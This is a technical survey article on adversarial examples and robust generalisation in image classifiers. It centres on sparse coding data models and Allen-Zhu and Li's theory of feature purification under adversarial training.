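# Sparse coding data models as a testbed for theories of adversarial examples and robust generalisation

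## Adversarial examples, and why theorists study them on artificial data

A sparse coding data model generates artificial inputs by adding up a few items from a fixed dictionary and then adding some noise. Machine learning theorists use such data to study adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly so that a trained network gets them wrong. Researchers can only observe this weakness with photographs, but with sparse coding data they can prove where it comes from, at least for small networks. In these proofs, ordinary training produces a network that is almost always right on new inputs but almost always wrong once an adversary can alter them slightly.

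### Perturbations, norms and two kinds of error

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input x is a list of d numbers; for a small colour photograph, these are the brightness values of its pixels, three per pixel. Most of the theory deals with two classes. The true label y is then +1 or −1, and the network computes a single number f(x), whose sign is its prediction. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a quantity that grows as the predictions on the training examples get worse.

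An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to an input x, chosen to make the classifier err while the true label stays the same. Its size is measured by a norm. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The norm ball of radius τ around x is the set of all points within distance τ of x. The choice of norm can greatly change the measured size of a perturbation. For example, an image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number by 8/255 of the brightness range produces a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 but an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7.

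Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, a study of adversarial training on sparse coding data, define two error rates for a random input x with label y:

clean error = Pr[ sign(f(x)) ≠ y ]

robust error = Pr[ some δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ τ gives sign(f(x + δ)) ≠ y ]

Here p is 2 or ∞. Since δ = 0 is always allowed, the robust error is never below the clean error, and can be far above it. Guessing at random between two classes gives a clean error of 50%, but robust error can reach 100%. Accuracy, clean or robust, is one minus the corresponding error. Robust generalisation means low robust error on new inputs, not only on the training set.

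### The puzzle

The modern discussion of adversarial examples began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an input that would make a network misclassify it. For every network and sample they tried, they found one that was hard to see. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 200 units, classified handwritten digits from MNIST and got only 1.54% of new ones wrong. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changes averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger disturbance, caused no errors.

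So the network tolerates noise and fails only in particular directions. Different networks share some of these directions. When Szegedy and colleagues fed the altered digits to a second network with smaller layers, it misclassified 20.3% of them. Some of the effect remained when the two networks shared no training images, which is hard to explain if the directions are accidents of a single training run.

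### How attacks and adversarial training work

Finding the worst δ exactly is usually too hard, so attackers follow the gradient, the direction in input space along which the output changes fastest. The fast gradient method (FGM) does this in one step. It computes the gradient ∇f(x) and picks the δ inside the ball that lowers y·f the most if the network were linear:

for ℓ2: δ = −τ y ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂

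for ℓ∞: δ = −τ y sign(∇f(x))

The ℓ∞ version came first. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of f.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point in the ball, take a short step that raises the loss L, move the result back to the nearest point of the ball if it has left it, and go round again:

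xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the move back into the ball. In training on CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, counting brightness from 0 to 255.

Adversarial training uses such an attack at every training step. For each batch, it attacks the current network on every example, then updates the weights on the perturbed examples with their original labels. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a min-max problem of finding the weights θ that minimise the largest loss any allowed δ can cause, averaged over the data. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights at the worst-case point if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

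The strength of the attack used in training matters. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and fast-gradient examples, and one digit-recognition network's error under the fast-gradient attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large-radius one-step attacks showed no resistance to PGD.

Robust error depends on every δ in the ball, but an attack tries only some of them, so the error measured under an attack is only a lower bound on robust error. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 45.8%. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images when it was trained only on clean images.

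Robustness has improved since, though less than hoped. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with entries up to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model there has an accuracy of 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Changes that most people would not notice therefore still lower its accuracy by about 18 percentage points. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that near-invisible changes also lowered the accuracy of two newer, openly available models that answer questions about pictures, though in one of them, Llama 3.2 Vision, the loss levelled off at around 10 percentage points.

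### Three explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas early guesses had blamed their extreme non-linearity. In a linear classifier with weights w, a perturbation η changes the output by w·η. If each coordinate may move by at most ε, the worst choice is η = ε sign(w), which shifts the output by εmn, where n is the number of coordinates and m is the average weight size. For 10,000 coordinates, weights of size 0.1 and changes of 0.01, the shift is 10. Changes with random signs would mostly cancel and give a shift of about 0.1, which is why noise does so little harm. A linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under this attack with ε = 0.25.

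The arithmetic holds for linear models, but it is less clear whether it carries over to deep networks. Networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) are linear within each of many regions of input space, and the hypothesis predicts that an image and its attacked version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that a network bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. This refutes the literal claim but is weaker evidence against the general idea, because a function can bend many times and still rise steadily.

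A second, statistical explanation is that the training set may be too small in high dimension. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that for a mixture of two Gaussian clouds, one training example can be enough for low clean error, but any learning algorithm needs many more for low robust error. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified every training image correctly, even under adversarial perturbation, but reached only 47% robust accuracy on new images.

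*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the third explanation. It argues that adversarial examples arise from patterns in images that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse, rather than from a malfunction. The paper defines a feature as any function g from inputs to numbers, scaled to mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·g(x) is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive even after an adversary picks the worst δ for each input. Features that are useful but not robustly useful are called non-robust. Clean training rewards only correlation with the label, so it does nothing to discourage the use of non-robust features.

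In their main experiment, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, drew a target class at random, perturbed the image slightly until a normally trained network classified it as the target, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting data set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as ships, for example. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, against 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. Almost nothing linked the training images to their new labels except the perturbations, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the class in real photographs.

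"Almost" is needed because the perturbation might also slightly strengthen a robust feature, and a follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh found a small leak of this kind. A second version of the experiment guards against this by using a fixed rule to set the new label from the old one, so every visible cue points consistently to a wrong class and can only lower test accuracy. Accuracy was still 43.7%.

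This is strong evidence that non-robust features exist and that networks use them. It does not show that they are the only cause of adversarial examples, as Ilyas and colleagues say explicitly. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples from which no network could learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. It is also unclear what a non-robust feature is. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small predictive patterns entangled with the larger, robust patterns that people recognise.

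### What photographs cannot settle

Nobody has a list of the features in a photograph. Ilyas and colleagues say they cannot manipulate these features directly, so they use trained networks as a substitute. In one experiment, they rebuilt each training image so that it matched the original only in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Training on the rebuilt images, without adversarial examples, then produced a fairly robust classifier. But "robust feature" here means whatever that network's last hidden layer responds to, so the experiment leaves open whether adversarial training discards whole features or repairs parts of them.

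It is also unknown how robust a CIFAR-10 classifier could be. The best model's 75.28% may be close to a ceiling or far below it. Work by Schmidt and colleagues suggests that the size of the data set may be a limit. Network size matters too, since Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training could leave small networks giving the same answer to every input. The loss of clean accuracy is equally hard to interpret. Bunzel puts it at an average of 7.59 percentage points for CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. Ilyas and colleagues describe one toy problem in which greater robustness necessarily reduces accuracy, and a very similar one in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but clean training doesn't find it. No one knows which of the two CIFAR-10 resembles.

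With photographs, researchers assume that a small perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* by using a synthetic task. Each input lists pieces of evidence for several classes, and the true label is the class with the largest total. They recompute the totals after every attack to check whether the label has changed.

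### Why sparse coding

An artificial data model is useful for studying adversarial examples if its features are known by construction. It should also have a classifier that is provably robust at a stated radius. Then, if a network of suitable size trained on enough data fails at that radius, the failure is due to the training, not the task. The training must also be simple enough to analyse mathematically from random starting weights to the finished network.

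That last requirement rules out many approaches. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues holds for every learning algorithm, so it does not identify the weights that gradient descent will find. Allen-Zhu and Li criticise earlier theory for studying either arbitrary functions or only linear learners, whose features are fixed in advance. Such learners cannot be used to study how adversarial training changes features.

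Theorists could borrow sparse coding from research on vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary of patterns that would let them rebuild each small patch of a natural photograph using only a few of the patterns. The patterns they found looked like short, oriented edges, much like those to which certain cells in the visual cortex respond. Researchers have since used the same idea to model text and speech.

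The dictionary gives theorists a known set of features. Only a few are active in any one input, so a classifier can ignore weak responses and withstand perturbations that would defeat any linear rule. Allen-Zhu and Li could also follow gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network trained on such data, first on clean examples and then on adversarial ones. They use the model as a "bridging tool" for distinguishing clean training from adversarial training, and do not set out to show that neural networks perform sparse coding.

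## How the sparse data generator works, and what a robust classifier for it looks like

To make one input, the generator draws a hidden vector z, uses its entries as the amounts in which to add up the dictionary columns, and then adds noise:

x = Mz + ξ

The label depends only on z, but the classifier gets only x. The rule doesn't specify many details, such as how large the entries of z may be and how strong the noise is. Allen-Zhu and Li specify them all, and their choices determine whether a robust classifier exists and how complicated it has to be.

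### The dictionary and the hidden vector

In Allen-Zhu and Li's main setting, M is a d × d matrix with orthonormal columns. The dot product of x with column M_j therefore equals z_j plus a little noise, and the other features do not affect it. They say that their results extend to dictionaries with fewer columns than dimensions and to columns that are only nearly orthogonal. They prefer the exactly orthogonal case because it rules out overlap between columns as an explanation for any fragility. If the columns overlapped, a neuron tuned to one feature would also respond weakly to others.

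The hidden vector has to meet the following conditions, where "about" allows for a constant factor that does not depend on d:

- The entries are independent of each other, and each is as likely to take a value as its negative.
- Each entry is either 0 or has a size between 1/√k and 1.
- The average of z_j² is about 1/d.
- An entry has a size of about 1/√k with probability at least about k/d, and a size of exactly 1 with probability at least about 1/d.
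- k is at most d^0.499, which is just under the square root of d.

A typical input therefore has about k active features out of d, and its signal part Mz has length about 1. Many active entries are close to the minimum size, and occasionally one reaches the maximum.

The minimum size of the nonzero entries matters most for robustness. Because no entry lies strictly between 0 and 1/√k, a classifier can place a threshold in that gap to tell an absent feature from a weak one. If nonzero entries could be arbitrarily close to zero, any threshold would cut off some features that are present.

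The occasional large entries prevent a classifier from simply cubing every coefficient before adding them up. Cubing would shrink small disturbances to almost nothing without a threshold, but it can also produce the wrong label. Suppose one entry has size 1 and fifty others have size 0.14. The label depends on the plain sum, in which the fifty small entries can outweigh the large one. After cubing, the fifty together contribute at most 0.14, so the large entry always determines the result. To classify such inputs correctly, a polynomial must be close to a straight line for large coefficients, and a low-degree polynomial cannot do that and also be nearly flat near zero.

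The proofs about training use the assumptions of independence and symmetry. Because the features are independent, the many small contributions from those a neuron is not tuned to rarely add up to enough to push it over its threshold. Symmetry makes z and −z equally likely, so the effects of those other features on the average gradient nearly cancel. The cap on k keeps the number of active features small enough that a weak response to all features has little effect on ordinary inputs.

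### The label and the noise

The label is a weighted vote of the active features:

y = sign(⟨w*, z⟩)

All the weights in w* have a similar size, so no single feature determines the label and a classifier has to use all d of them. The size of the sum, |⟨w*, z⟩|, is the input's margin. It is typically about 1, but some inputs have margins so close to zero that no classifier could be robust on them. Allen-Zhu and Li show that the share of inputs with a margin below t is at most of order t + 1/√k.

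The noise has two parts:

ξ = ξ′ + Mξ″

The first part of the noise, ξ′, is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σ/√d in each coordinate, where σ can be any constant. Its total length is about σ, so it can be several times as long as the signal. The second part, the spike noise ξ″, is added along the dictionary columns. Its entries are independent with mean zero, and they stay below 1/k^0.501. This is only just under the smallest size a real feature can have, so spike noise can look much like a faint feature.

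Noise on this scale makes it useful for ordinary training to find the individual dictionary columns, because a network that checks each feature separately can filter out the noise. The noise does not cause the trained networks' fragility, since the theorems about training also hold when ξ = 0.

Other theorists have reused the generator with small changes. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the orthogonal dictionary and the gap below 1/√k but uses only Gaussian noise. Here the vote determines only the probability of each label, so even the right features cannot predict the label perfectly.

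### A linear classifier in numbers

Suppose d = 10,000, k = 50, and M is the identity matrix, so feature j is coordinate j. We leave out the noise for now. About 50 coordinates are active, each with the value ±1/√50, or about ±0.14. Every weight in w* is +1 or −1. The input then has a length of about 1, and its margin is typically 1, because a sum of 50 terms of ±0.14 has a standard deviation of 1.

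This example leaves out the rare large entries. The figures that follow are calculated without the constants, because the theorems establish how the radii scale as d and k grow, not their values at any particular size.

The obvious classifier copies the labelling rule and adds up all the coordinates with the right signs, f(x) = ⟨w*, Mᵀx⟩. It is always right on clean, noiseless data. An adversary can defeat it by moving every coordinate by 0.0001 against the label. Each change is about 1,400 times smaller than an active entry, but 10,000 of them shift the output by 1, which cancels the margin. The perturbation's ℓ2 norm is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, or 1/√d. Goodfellow and colleagues described this effect in 2014.

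Choosing other weights does not help. For any weight vector w, the typical size of ⟨w, z⟩ is about ‖w‖/√d, because each z_j² averages 1/d. An ℓ2 perturbation of radius τ can shift the output by τ‖w‖, which matches the typical output at τ = 1/√d. Using fewer coordinates or smaller weights reduces the typical output and the largest possible shift in proportion.

### A gated classifier in numbers

A gate changes this. Allen-Zhu and Li consider a classifier that uses the same weights but counts a coefficient only if it is at least half the minimum size of a real feature:

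f(x) = Σ_j w*_j ⟨M_j, x⟩ · 1{ |⟨M_j, x⟩| ≥ 1/(2√k) }

The indicator 1{...} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example the threshold is 0.07. On clean inputs the gated classifier gives the same output as the linear one, because all active entries pass and the others are zero. Under attack, small changes to the 9,950 inactive coordinates no longer affect the output. As long as the ℓ2 radius is below 0.07, the adversary cannot open or close any gate and can change the output only through the 50 coordinates that are already open. Spreading a perturbation of length τ over them shifts the output by at most τ√50. To cancel a margin of 1, τ has to reach 0.14, or 1/√k.

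| In the example | Linear | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 radius that flips an input with margin 1 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| ℓ∞ radius that flips an input with margin 1 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Robust error at ℓ2 radius 0.03 | over 99% | about 17% |
| Clean error with Gaussian noise 1.5 times as long as the signal | about 31% | under 5% |

The last two rows treat the margin as a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1. At a radius of 0.03, the gated classifier fails on every input whose margin is below 0.21, which is 17% of inputs. The theory guarantees a robust error close to zero only when k is large and the radius is well below 1/√k, and k = 50 is small.

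The gate stops random noise in the same way. When σ = 1.5, the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.015, far below the threshold of 0.07, so noise alone almost never opens a gate. Only the noise on the 50 active coordinates gets through, whereas the linear classifier adds up the noise from all 10,000. Allen-Zhu and Li note that once the noise is large enough, neither a linear classifier nor a constant-degree polynomial achieves useful clean accuracy.

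They also describe the radius of 1/√k as optimal, meaning that no classifier can improve on it by more than a constant factor. In the example, we can start with an input with margin 1, switch off seven of the active features that support its label, and switch on seven others that oppose it. This gives an equally ordinary input with margin −1 and the opposite label. The two inputs are 0.53 apart, so no classifier can classify both correctly under all perturbations of radius 0.27 or more.

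### Building the gate from ReLU neurons

A two-layer ReLU network can do nearly the same calculation. For each feature it needs a pair of neurons, one for positive and one for negative coefficients:

f(x) ≈ Σ_j w*_j [ ReLU(⟨M_j, x⟩ − b) − ReLU(−⟨M_j, x⟩ − b) ]

With b close to 1/(2√k), both neurons output zero when the coefficient is small. Unlike the indicator, a ReLU also subtracts b from any input above the threshold. This only rescales the output if all active entries have the same size, but otherwise it shrinks small features proportionally more than large ones. In the training analysis, Allen-Zhu and Li therefore set the threshold slightly lower, on the order of 1/k^0.5001, and the distortion disappears as k grows.

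Xing and colleagues avoid the issue by defining a neuron that outputs its input unchanged when the input's magnitude is at least some threshold, and outputs zero otherwise. They also work out where to set the threshold. If a neuron's weight vector has length one and points along a single column, Gaussian noise changes its input by about 1/√d, while an active feature changes it by at least 1/√k. Any threshold well inside this range blocks the noise and admits the feature. In the example, the range runs from 0.01 to 0.14. The range shrinks to nothing as k approaches d, so the threshold doesn't help when most features are active.

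Thresholds make the network robust only if each neuron's feature is pure, meaning that its weights point along a single dictionary column. If the weights were spread over many columns, the adversary could again activate the neuron by perturbing the input slightly along each one. A robust network for this data therefore needs both thresholds and pure features.

### The same idea as a filter in front of a classifier

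Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues found a similar advantage two years before Allen-Zhu and Li. In *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018), they put a filter in front of a classifier. The filter rewrites the input in a fixed orthonormal basis, keeps the K largest of the N coefficients and sets the rest to zero. They proved that, for linear classifiers with random weights, the filter reduces the effect of an ℓ∞ attack of size ε by a factor of roughly K/N. In the numerical example, K/N is 50/10,000, or 1/200, which equals the ratio of the two ℓ∞ radii in the table.

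Their proof also requires the smallest coefficient that the filter keeps to exceed 2ε times the largest ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute entries) of any basis vector. Otherwise, the attack could change which coefficients the filter keeps. When M is the identity, that norm is 1, so ε must be less than half the size of an active entry, which is the same 0.07 threshold as before.

*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018) reports results for telling handwritten 3s from 7s at ε = 0.25, a task on which Goodfellow and colleagues had also broken a linear model. Without a filter, the linear classifier scored 98.20% on clean images and 0% under attack. With a filter that kept 2% of the coefficients, it scored 98.59% on clean images, 97.31% against an attacker who knew only the classifier, and 94.62% against one who also knew the filter. Digits on a plain background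 are an easy case, and these results don't show whether colour photographs are sparse enough for the defence to work. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues explain that keeping fewer coefficients lets the defence tolerate larger perturbations but distorts any image that is only approximately sparse. In their experiments, keeping 1–5% worked best.

Sparse weights can also give some robustness without a gate. Steunou (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compared ordinary principal component analysis, which summarises an image by a few weighted sums of its pixels, with a variant that forces most of the weights to be zero. For a linear classifier on these sums, the radius within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change grows as the combined weights on the pixels shrink. With a small non-linear network instead, the sparse variant still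 lost accuracy more slowly under strong attacks. But it uses the same pixels for every image, whereas a gate makes a new selection for each input. A fixed selection would not be enough on the generator's data, because each of the d features matters for some inputs and the 1/√d limit applies to every linear rule.

### What kernels and polynomials cannot do

There are many models between a linear classifier and a trained network, and Allen-Zhu and Li ask whether any of the simpler ones could be robust on this data. They consider polynomials of constant degree and the neural tangent kernel of their own network. A tangent kernel compares two inputs by computing the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights θ at each input and taking the dot product:

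K(x, x′) = ⟨∇_θ f(x), ∇_θ f(x′)⟩

The value indicates how far a small training step on x′ moves the output at x. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Training such a network amounts to finding the best weighted sum of fixed features, namely the gradients at the random starting weights. The network never learns features of its own. For the two-layer network studied here, the resulting function has the form

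p(x) = Σ_i ⟨x, v_i⟩ · s_i(x)

where s_i(x) depends on whether neuron i is switched on at its random starting weights w_i, and only the vectors v_i are free.

The theorem uses the easiest data, with M equal to the identity and no noise, so that a linear classifier has zero clean error. Even then, for every choice of the v_i, the robust error of p is at least one half, up to a vanishing term, at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/k^100. A corollary extends this to every polynomial of constant degree. The bound covers every function in the class, so no training method can avoid it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that their adversarially trained network is robust at a much larger radius, about 1/k^1.76.

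The main text gives the sparsity in this theorem as k = 1/d^c, which is less than one and so cannot be a number of features. The full version in the appendix instead sets the radius to 1/d^c for a small constant c and lets k range from d^(c/100) to d^(0.5 − c/100). The radius equals 1/k^100 only at the lower end of that range. Once k exceeds d^c, the radius is larger than 1/k and even the gated classifier fails. The theorem therefore separates simple models from gated ones only when k is a very small power of d.

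The proof is easiest to follow for a polynomial q. Let δ be a dense perturbation within the radius that makes |q(δ)| about as large as possible, and let z be a sparse input. Each input involves only about k coordinates, so nearly all inputs can be sorted into about √d groups that have no coordinates in common. The proof bounds the total change in q from adding one input from each group, so most of them change q very little. For those inputs, q(z + δ) and q(−z + δ) both have the same sign as q(δ). But z and −z have opposite labels and are equally likely, so the polynomial gets at least one of the two wrong. Its error is therefore at least one half, and some models, such as the linear classifier, do worse.

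The polynomial fails because a nonzero polynomial cannot be exactly zero over a whole interval. If a classifier cubes each coordinate, a silent coordinate that the adversary has pushed to τ still contributes τ³, and d of them contribute dτ³. A higher degree makes each contribution smaller, but for any fixed degree a large enough d offsets this. Closed gates avoid the problem because each contributes exactly zero, so their total is zero for any d.

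Each of the kernel's neurons applies its threshold to a mixture of all d coordinates, given by a random vector w_i, so no neuron responds to one feature alone. A dense perturbation changes this mixture much more than a sparse input does, and the pattern of which neurons are on or off then carries almost no information about which features are present. In the proof, averaging over a little random noise turns p into a power series whose higher terms are negligible, so it behaves like a low-degree polynomial.

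The kernel part of the result contains a slip. In Allen-Zhu and Li's network, the gradient with respect to w_i is x times the sum of two indicators, one for each neuron of the pair, as their appendix states. But their definition of p and their proof use the difference of the indicators. This makes p(−x) equal p(x) for every x, so p is wrong on half of all clean inputs and the theorem holds without any adversary. With the correct sum and thresholds of zero, p is linear and fails as described above, but other thresholds would need an amended proof. The polynomial bound is more secure because, although Allen-Zhu and Li derive it from the kernel bound, the argument about z and −z applies to polynomials directly.

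Both bounds also apply only as d grows without limit. One step in the proof requires the radius, raised to a power of more than 200,000, to be at least 1/d. For k = 50 and a radius of 1/k^100, d would need to have more than 30 million digits. The constants are clearly loose, but a simple polynomial can still do well at realistic sizes. In the numerical example, where all active entries have the same size, cubing each coordinate raises the ℓ∞ radius needed to change the classification of a typical input from 0.0001 to about 0.006, compared with 0.02 for the gated classifier. The theorem supports the claim that gated classifiers are more robust in the limit, but it does not show that networks need gates for inputs the size of a photograph.

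### A robust network is within reach

The gated classifier exists regardless of these lower bounds. It is a two-layer ReLU network with one pair of neurons per feature, and Allen-Zhu and Li train networks with slightly more than d pairs, which is enough to represent it. They fix all output weights at 1, but reversing the weight vector of a feature's pair of neurons gives that feature a negative vote.

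Allen-Zhu and Li point out that in their setting a robust network also minimises the clean training objective. If a network trained on unlimited clean data is still fragile at a radius where the gated classifier is robust, the cause must be that gradient descent converges to a fragile network even though a robust one fits the clean data equally well.

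## How adversarial training removes the fragile part

Clean training on sparse coding data brings many neurons close to a pure feature, but not all the way. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that these neurons end up in roughly the following form, leaving out constants and each neuron's overall scale:

w_i ≈ M_j + v, with v = (k/d) Σ_{j′≠j} w*_{j′} M_{j′}

The first part is a single dictionary column. The second part, v, is a dense mixture that puts a small weight on nearly every other column. In their account, adversarial training mainly removes the dense mixtures and leaves the rest of each neuron in place, a process they call feature purification.

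### Why clean training keeps the mixture

Each step of gradient descent moves a neuron's weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average. The direction Mw*, the sum of all the columns multiplied by their voting weights, always correlates with the label, because y is the sign of ⟨w*, z⟩, so y⟨w*, z⟩ is never negative. A little of Mw* builds up in every neuron, even with unlimited data and weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

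The mixture does no harm on clean inputs. In the numerical example with d = 10,000 and k = 50, active entries have size 0.14 and the gates open at 0.07. Each weight in the mixture is k/d, or 0.005. On a clean input with margin 1, the mixture changes a neuron's reading by only 0.005, far too little to open a gate. If the gate is already open, the mixture's contribution has the same sign as the label and slightly supports the right answer. Removing the mixture would not reduce the clean loss, so gradient descent does not remove it. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that even a network that starts with pure features accumulates mixtures under further clean training.

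An adversary can exploit the mixture by shifting every coordinate by 0.0005 against the label, which makes a perturbation of length 0.05. The mixture adds up all 10,000 shifts and moves each neuron's reading by 0.025. Closed gates stay closed, but the 50 neurons with open gates pass the shift on, so the output changes by about 1.25. An input with margin 1 has an output of about 1.25 (1 from the features and 0.25 from the mixtures), so this change is enough to cancel it. In a network with pure features, the same perturbation would change the output by only 0.025, and flipping the predicted label would take a perturbation of length about 0.14.

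### What a perturbed example changes

When a neuron's gate is open, one step of adversarial training changes its weights by

η ℓ′ y (x + δ)

where η is the step size and ℓ′ is a positive number that grows as the prediction gets worse. We leave out weight decay. The clean part, yx, adds to the mixture as before. In the example, its component along the dense direction has length 0.01.

The perturbation has the opposite effect. FGM moves the input against the gradient of the output, which is the sum of the weight vectors of all neurons with open gates. The 50 mixtures in this sum point the same way, so their total length is 25, while the 50 pure features are at right angles to each other, so their sum has a length of only about 7. The perturbation therefore lies mostly along the dense direction, and yδ subtracts nearly its full length from the mixture. At a radius of 0.03, each step subtracts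 0.029 along the dense direction and adds only 0.01.

As the mixture shrinks, the FGM perturbation points more towards the active features and the removal slows, so some of the mixture may remain. Allen-Zhu and Li note that training against a weak attack may leave much of it in place. Their theorem implies that, with FGM, whatever remains no longer matters for the output.

### The two theorems

Theorem 5.3 deals with ℓ2 perturbations and is stated for k = d^0.36. A network first goes through clean training and then through adversarial training at a radius of at most 1/k^(0.5+c), where c is a small constant. Allen-Zhu and Li prove three things about the result:

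- The error under the attack used in training is close to zero. This holds for any attack that stays within the radius and varies smoothly with the input.
- If the attack is FGM, the robust error is also close to zero. The network withstands every perturbation within the radius on almost all inputs.
- The squared change in the weights, summed over all neurons, is o(1) relative to their total squared length, meaning that it becomes negligible as d grows.

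Before the adversarial phase, the same network has a robust error close to 100% at a radius of only 1/k^(0.5+10c). The radius after adversarial training is close to the optimal order of 1/√k. The adversarial phase is also shorter than clean training, taking about k²/η steps instead of about d/η. The appendix proves the guarantee for the average over this phase, so it holds for nearly every step but not necessarily the last.

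The change in the weights is small only when d is very large. The squared length of the mixture is about k²/d times that of the pure feature. For k = d^0.36, this ratio is about 8% when d is 10,000 and 2% when d is a million, again ignoring constants.

The appendix's proof that adversarial training beats clean training also requires the number of active features k to be between d^0.3334 and d^0.3999. For d = 10,000 that means between 22 and 39, so our example with k = 50 is slightly outside the proven range. The lower limit follows from the lengths in the FGM calculation. The open neurons' mixtures add up to k²/√d and their pure features to √k, so the mixtures dominate only if k is larger than d^(1/3). If k is smaller, attacking the active features directly is at least as effective, and clean training may already be about as robust as possible. The upper limit seems to come from the proof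 method, whose error terms grow like k^2.5/d.

Theorem 5.4 gives the corresponding result for ℓ∞ perturbations. It also requires the absolute values in each row and column of M to have a small sum, so that changing every coordinate slightly cannot change any one feature much. Clean training then fails at a radius of about 1/k², while adversarial training succeeds at about 1/k^1.75. For k = 50, these radii are 0.0004 and 0.001. Both are far below the 0.02 that the gated classifier can withstand, so the theorem proves an improvement but does not establish whether adversarial training gets near the best possible radius. The main text allows k to be a very small power of d, but the appendix corollary makes the comparison only for k between d^0.3334 and d^0.3999.

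### Why a one-step attack is enough

Training against FGM protects against every other attack of the same size, which is surprising because FGM tries only one perturbation per input. The proof suggests why. Allen-Zhu and Li split each neuron into a pure part, made up of its few large columns, and a remainder. They then compare the network with a simpler function in which every gate keeps its clean-input state when the input is perturbed. With the gates fixed, the output is linear in the input and also in the remainders.

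They prove that, for every perturbation within the radius, this function stays close to the real network on average. They also prove that if all the remainders are zero, the function's output on a perturbed input nearly equals the clean-trained network's output on the clean input. A robust solution therefore exists close to the starting point. Since the loss is also nearly convex in the remainders, gradient descent can reach an equally good solution without moving the weights far.

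The fixed gates probably also explain why FGM is sufficient. While the gates stay fixed, the network is linear in its input, so a step along the gradient is the worst perturbation of its length, and a network that withstands it withstands every other perturbation of that length. This holds only if the radius is too small to open or close many gates, which may be why one-step training at a large radius failed in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

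### Starting from a clean-trained network

Adversarial training usually starts from random weights, but the proof starts from a network already trained on clean data. Allen-Zhu and Li chose this order partly because it lets them compare each neuron before and after adversarial training. Two networks trained separately can compute nearly the same function with very different weights, which makes it hard to tell what adversarial training changed.

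Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification directly on CIFAR-10, and they also checked there whether the starting weights affect accuracy. They trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, against four attacks, once from random weights and once from clean-trained weights. Robust accuracy differed by at most 0.5 percentage points, while clean accuracy was 0.9 to 2.1 points higher with the clean-trained start. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, for example, robust accuracy was 45.7% from random weights and 46.0% from clean-trained weights. The order used in the proof, clean training followed by adversarial training, is therefore realistic, but similar accuracies don't show that the two networks learned the same features. Allen-Zhu and Li expect that training from random weights avoids the mixtures from the beginning, but they don't prove it.

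### The best networks, however they were trained

Xing and colleagues leave out gradient descent, so they don't have to consider the starting point. They ask which networks minimise the clean loss and which minimise the adversarial loss, meaning the loss on perturbed inputs. In the networks they consider, each neuron contains at most m features of similar strength, where m is much smaller than d/k. This impurity differs from that of a dense mixture, in which a neuron contains one strong feature and tiny amounts of nearly all the others.

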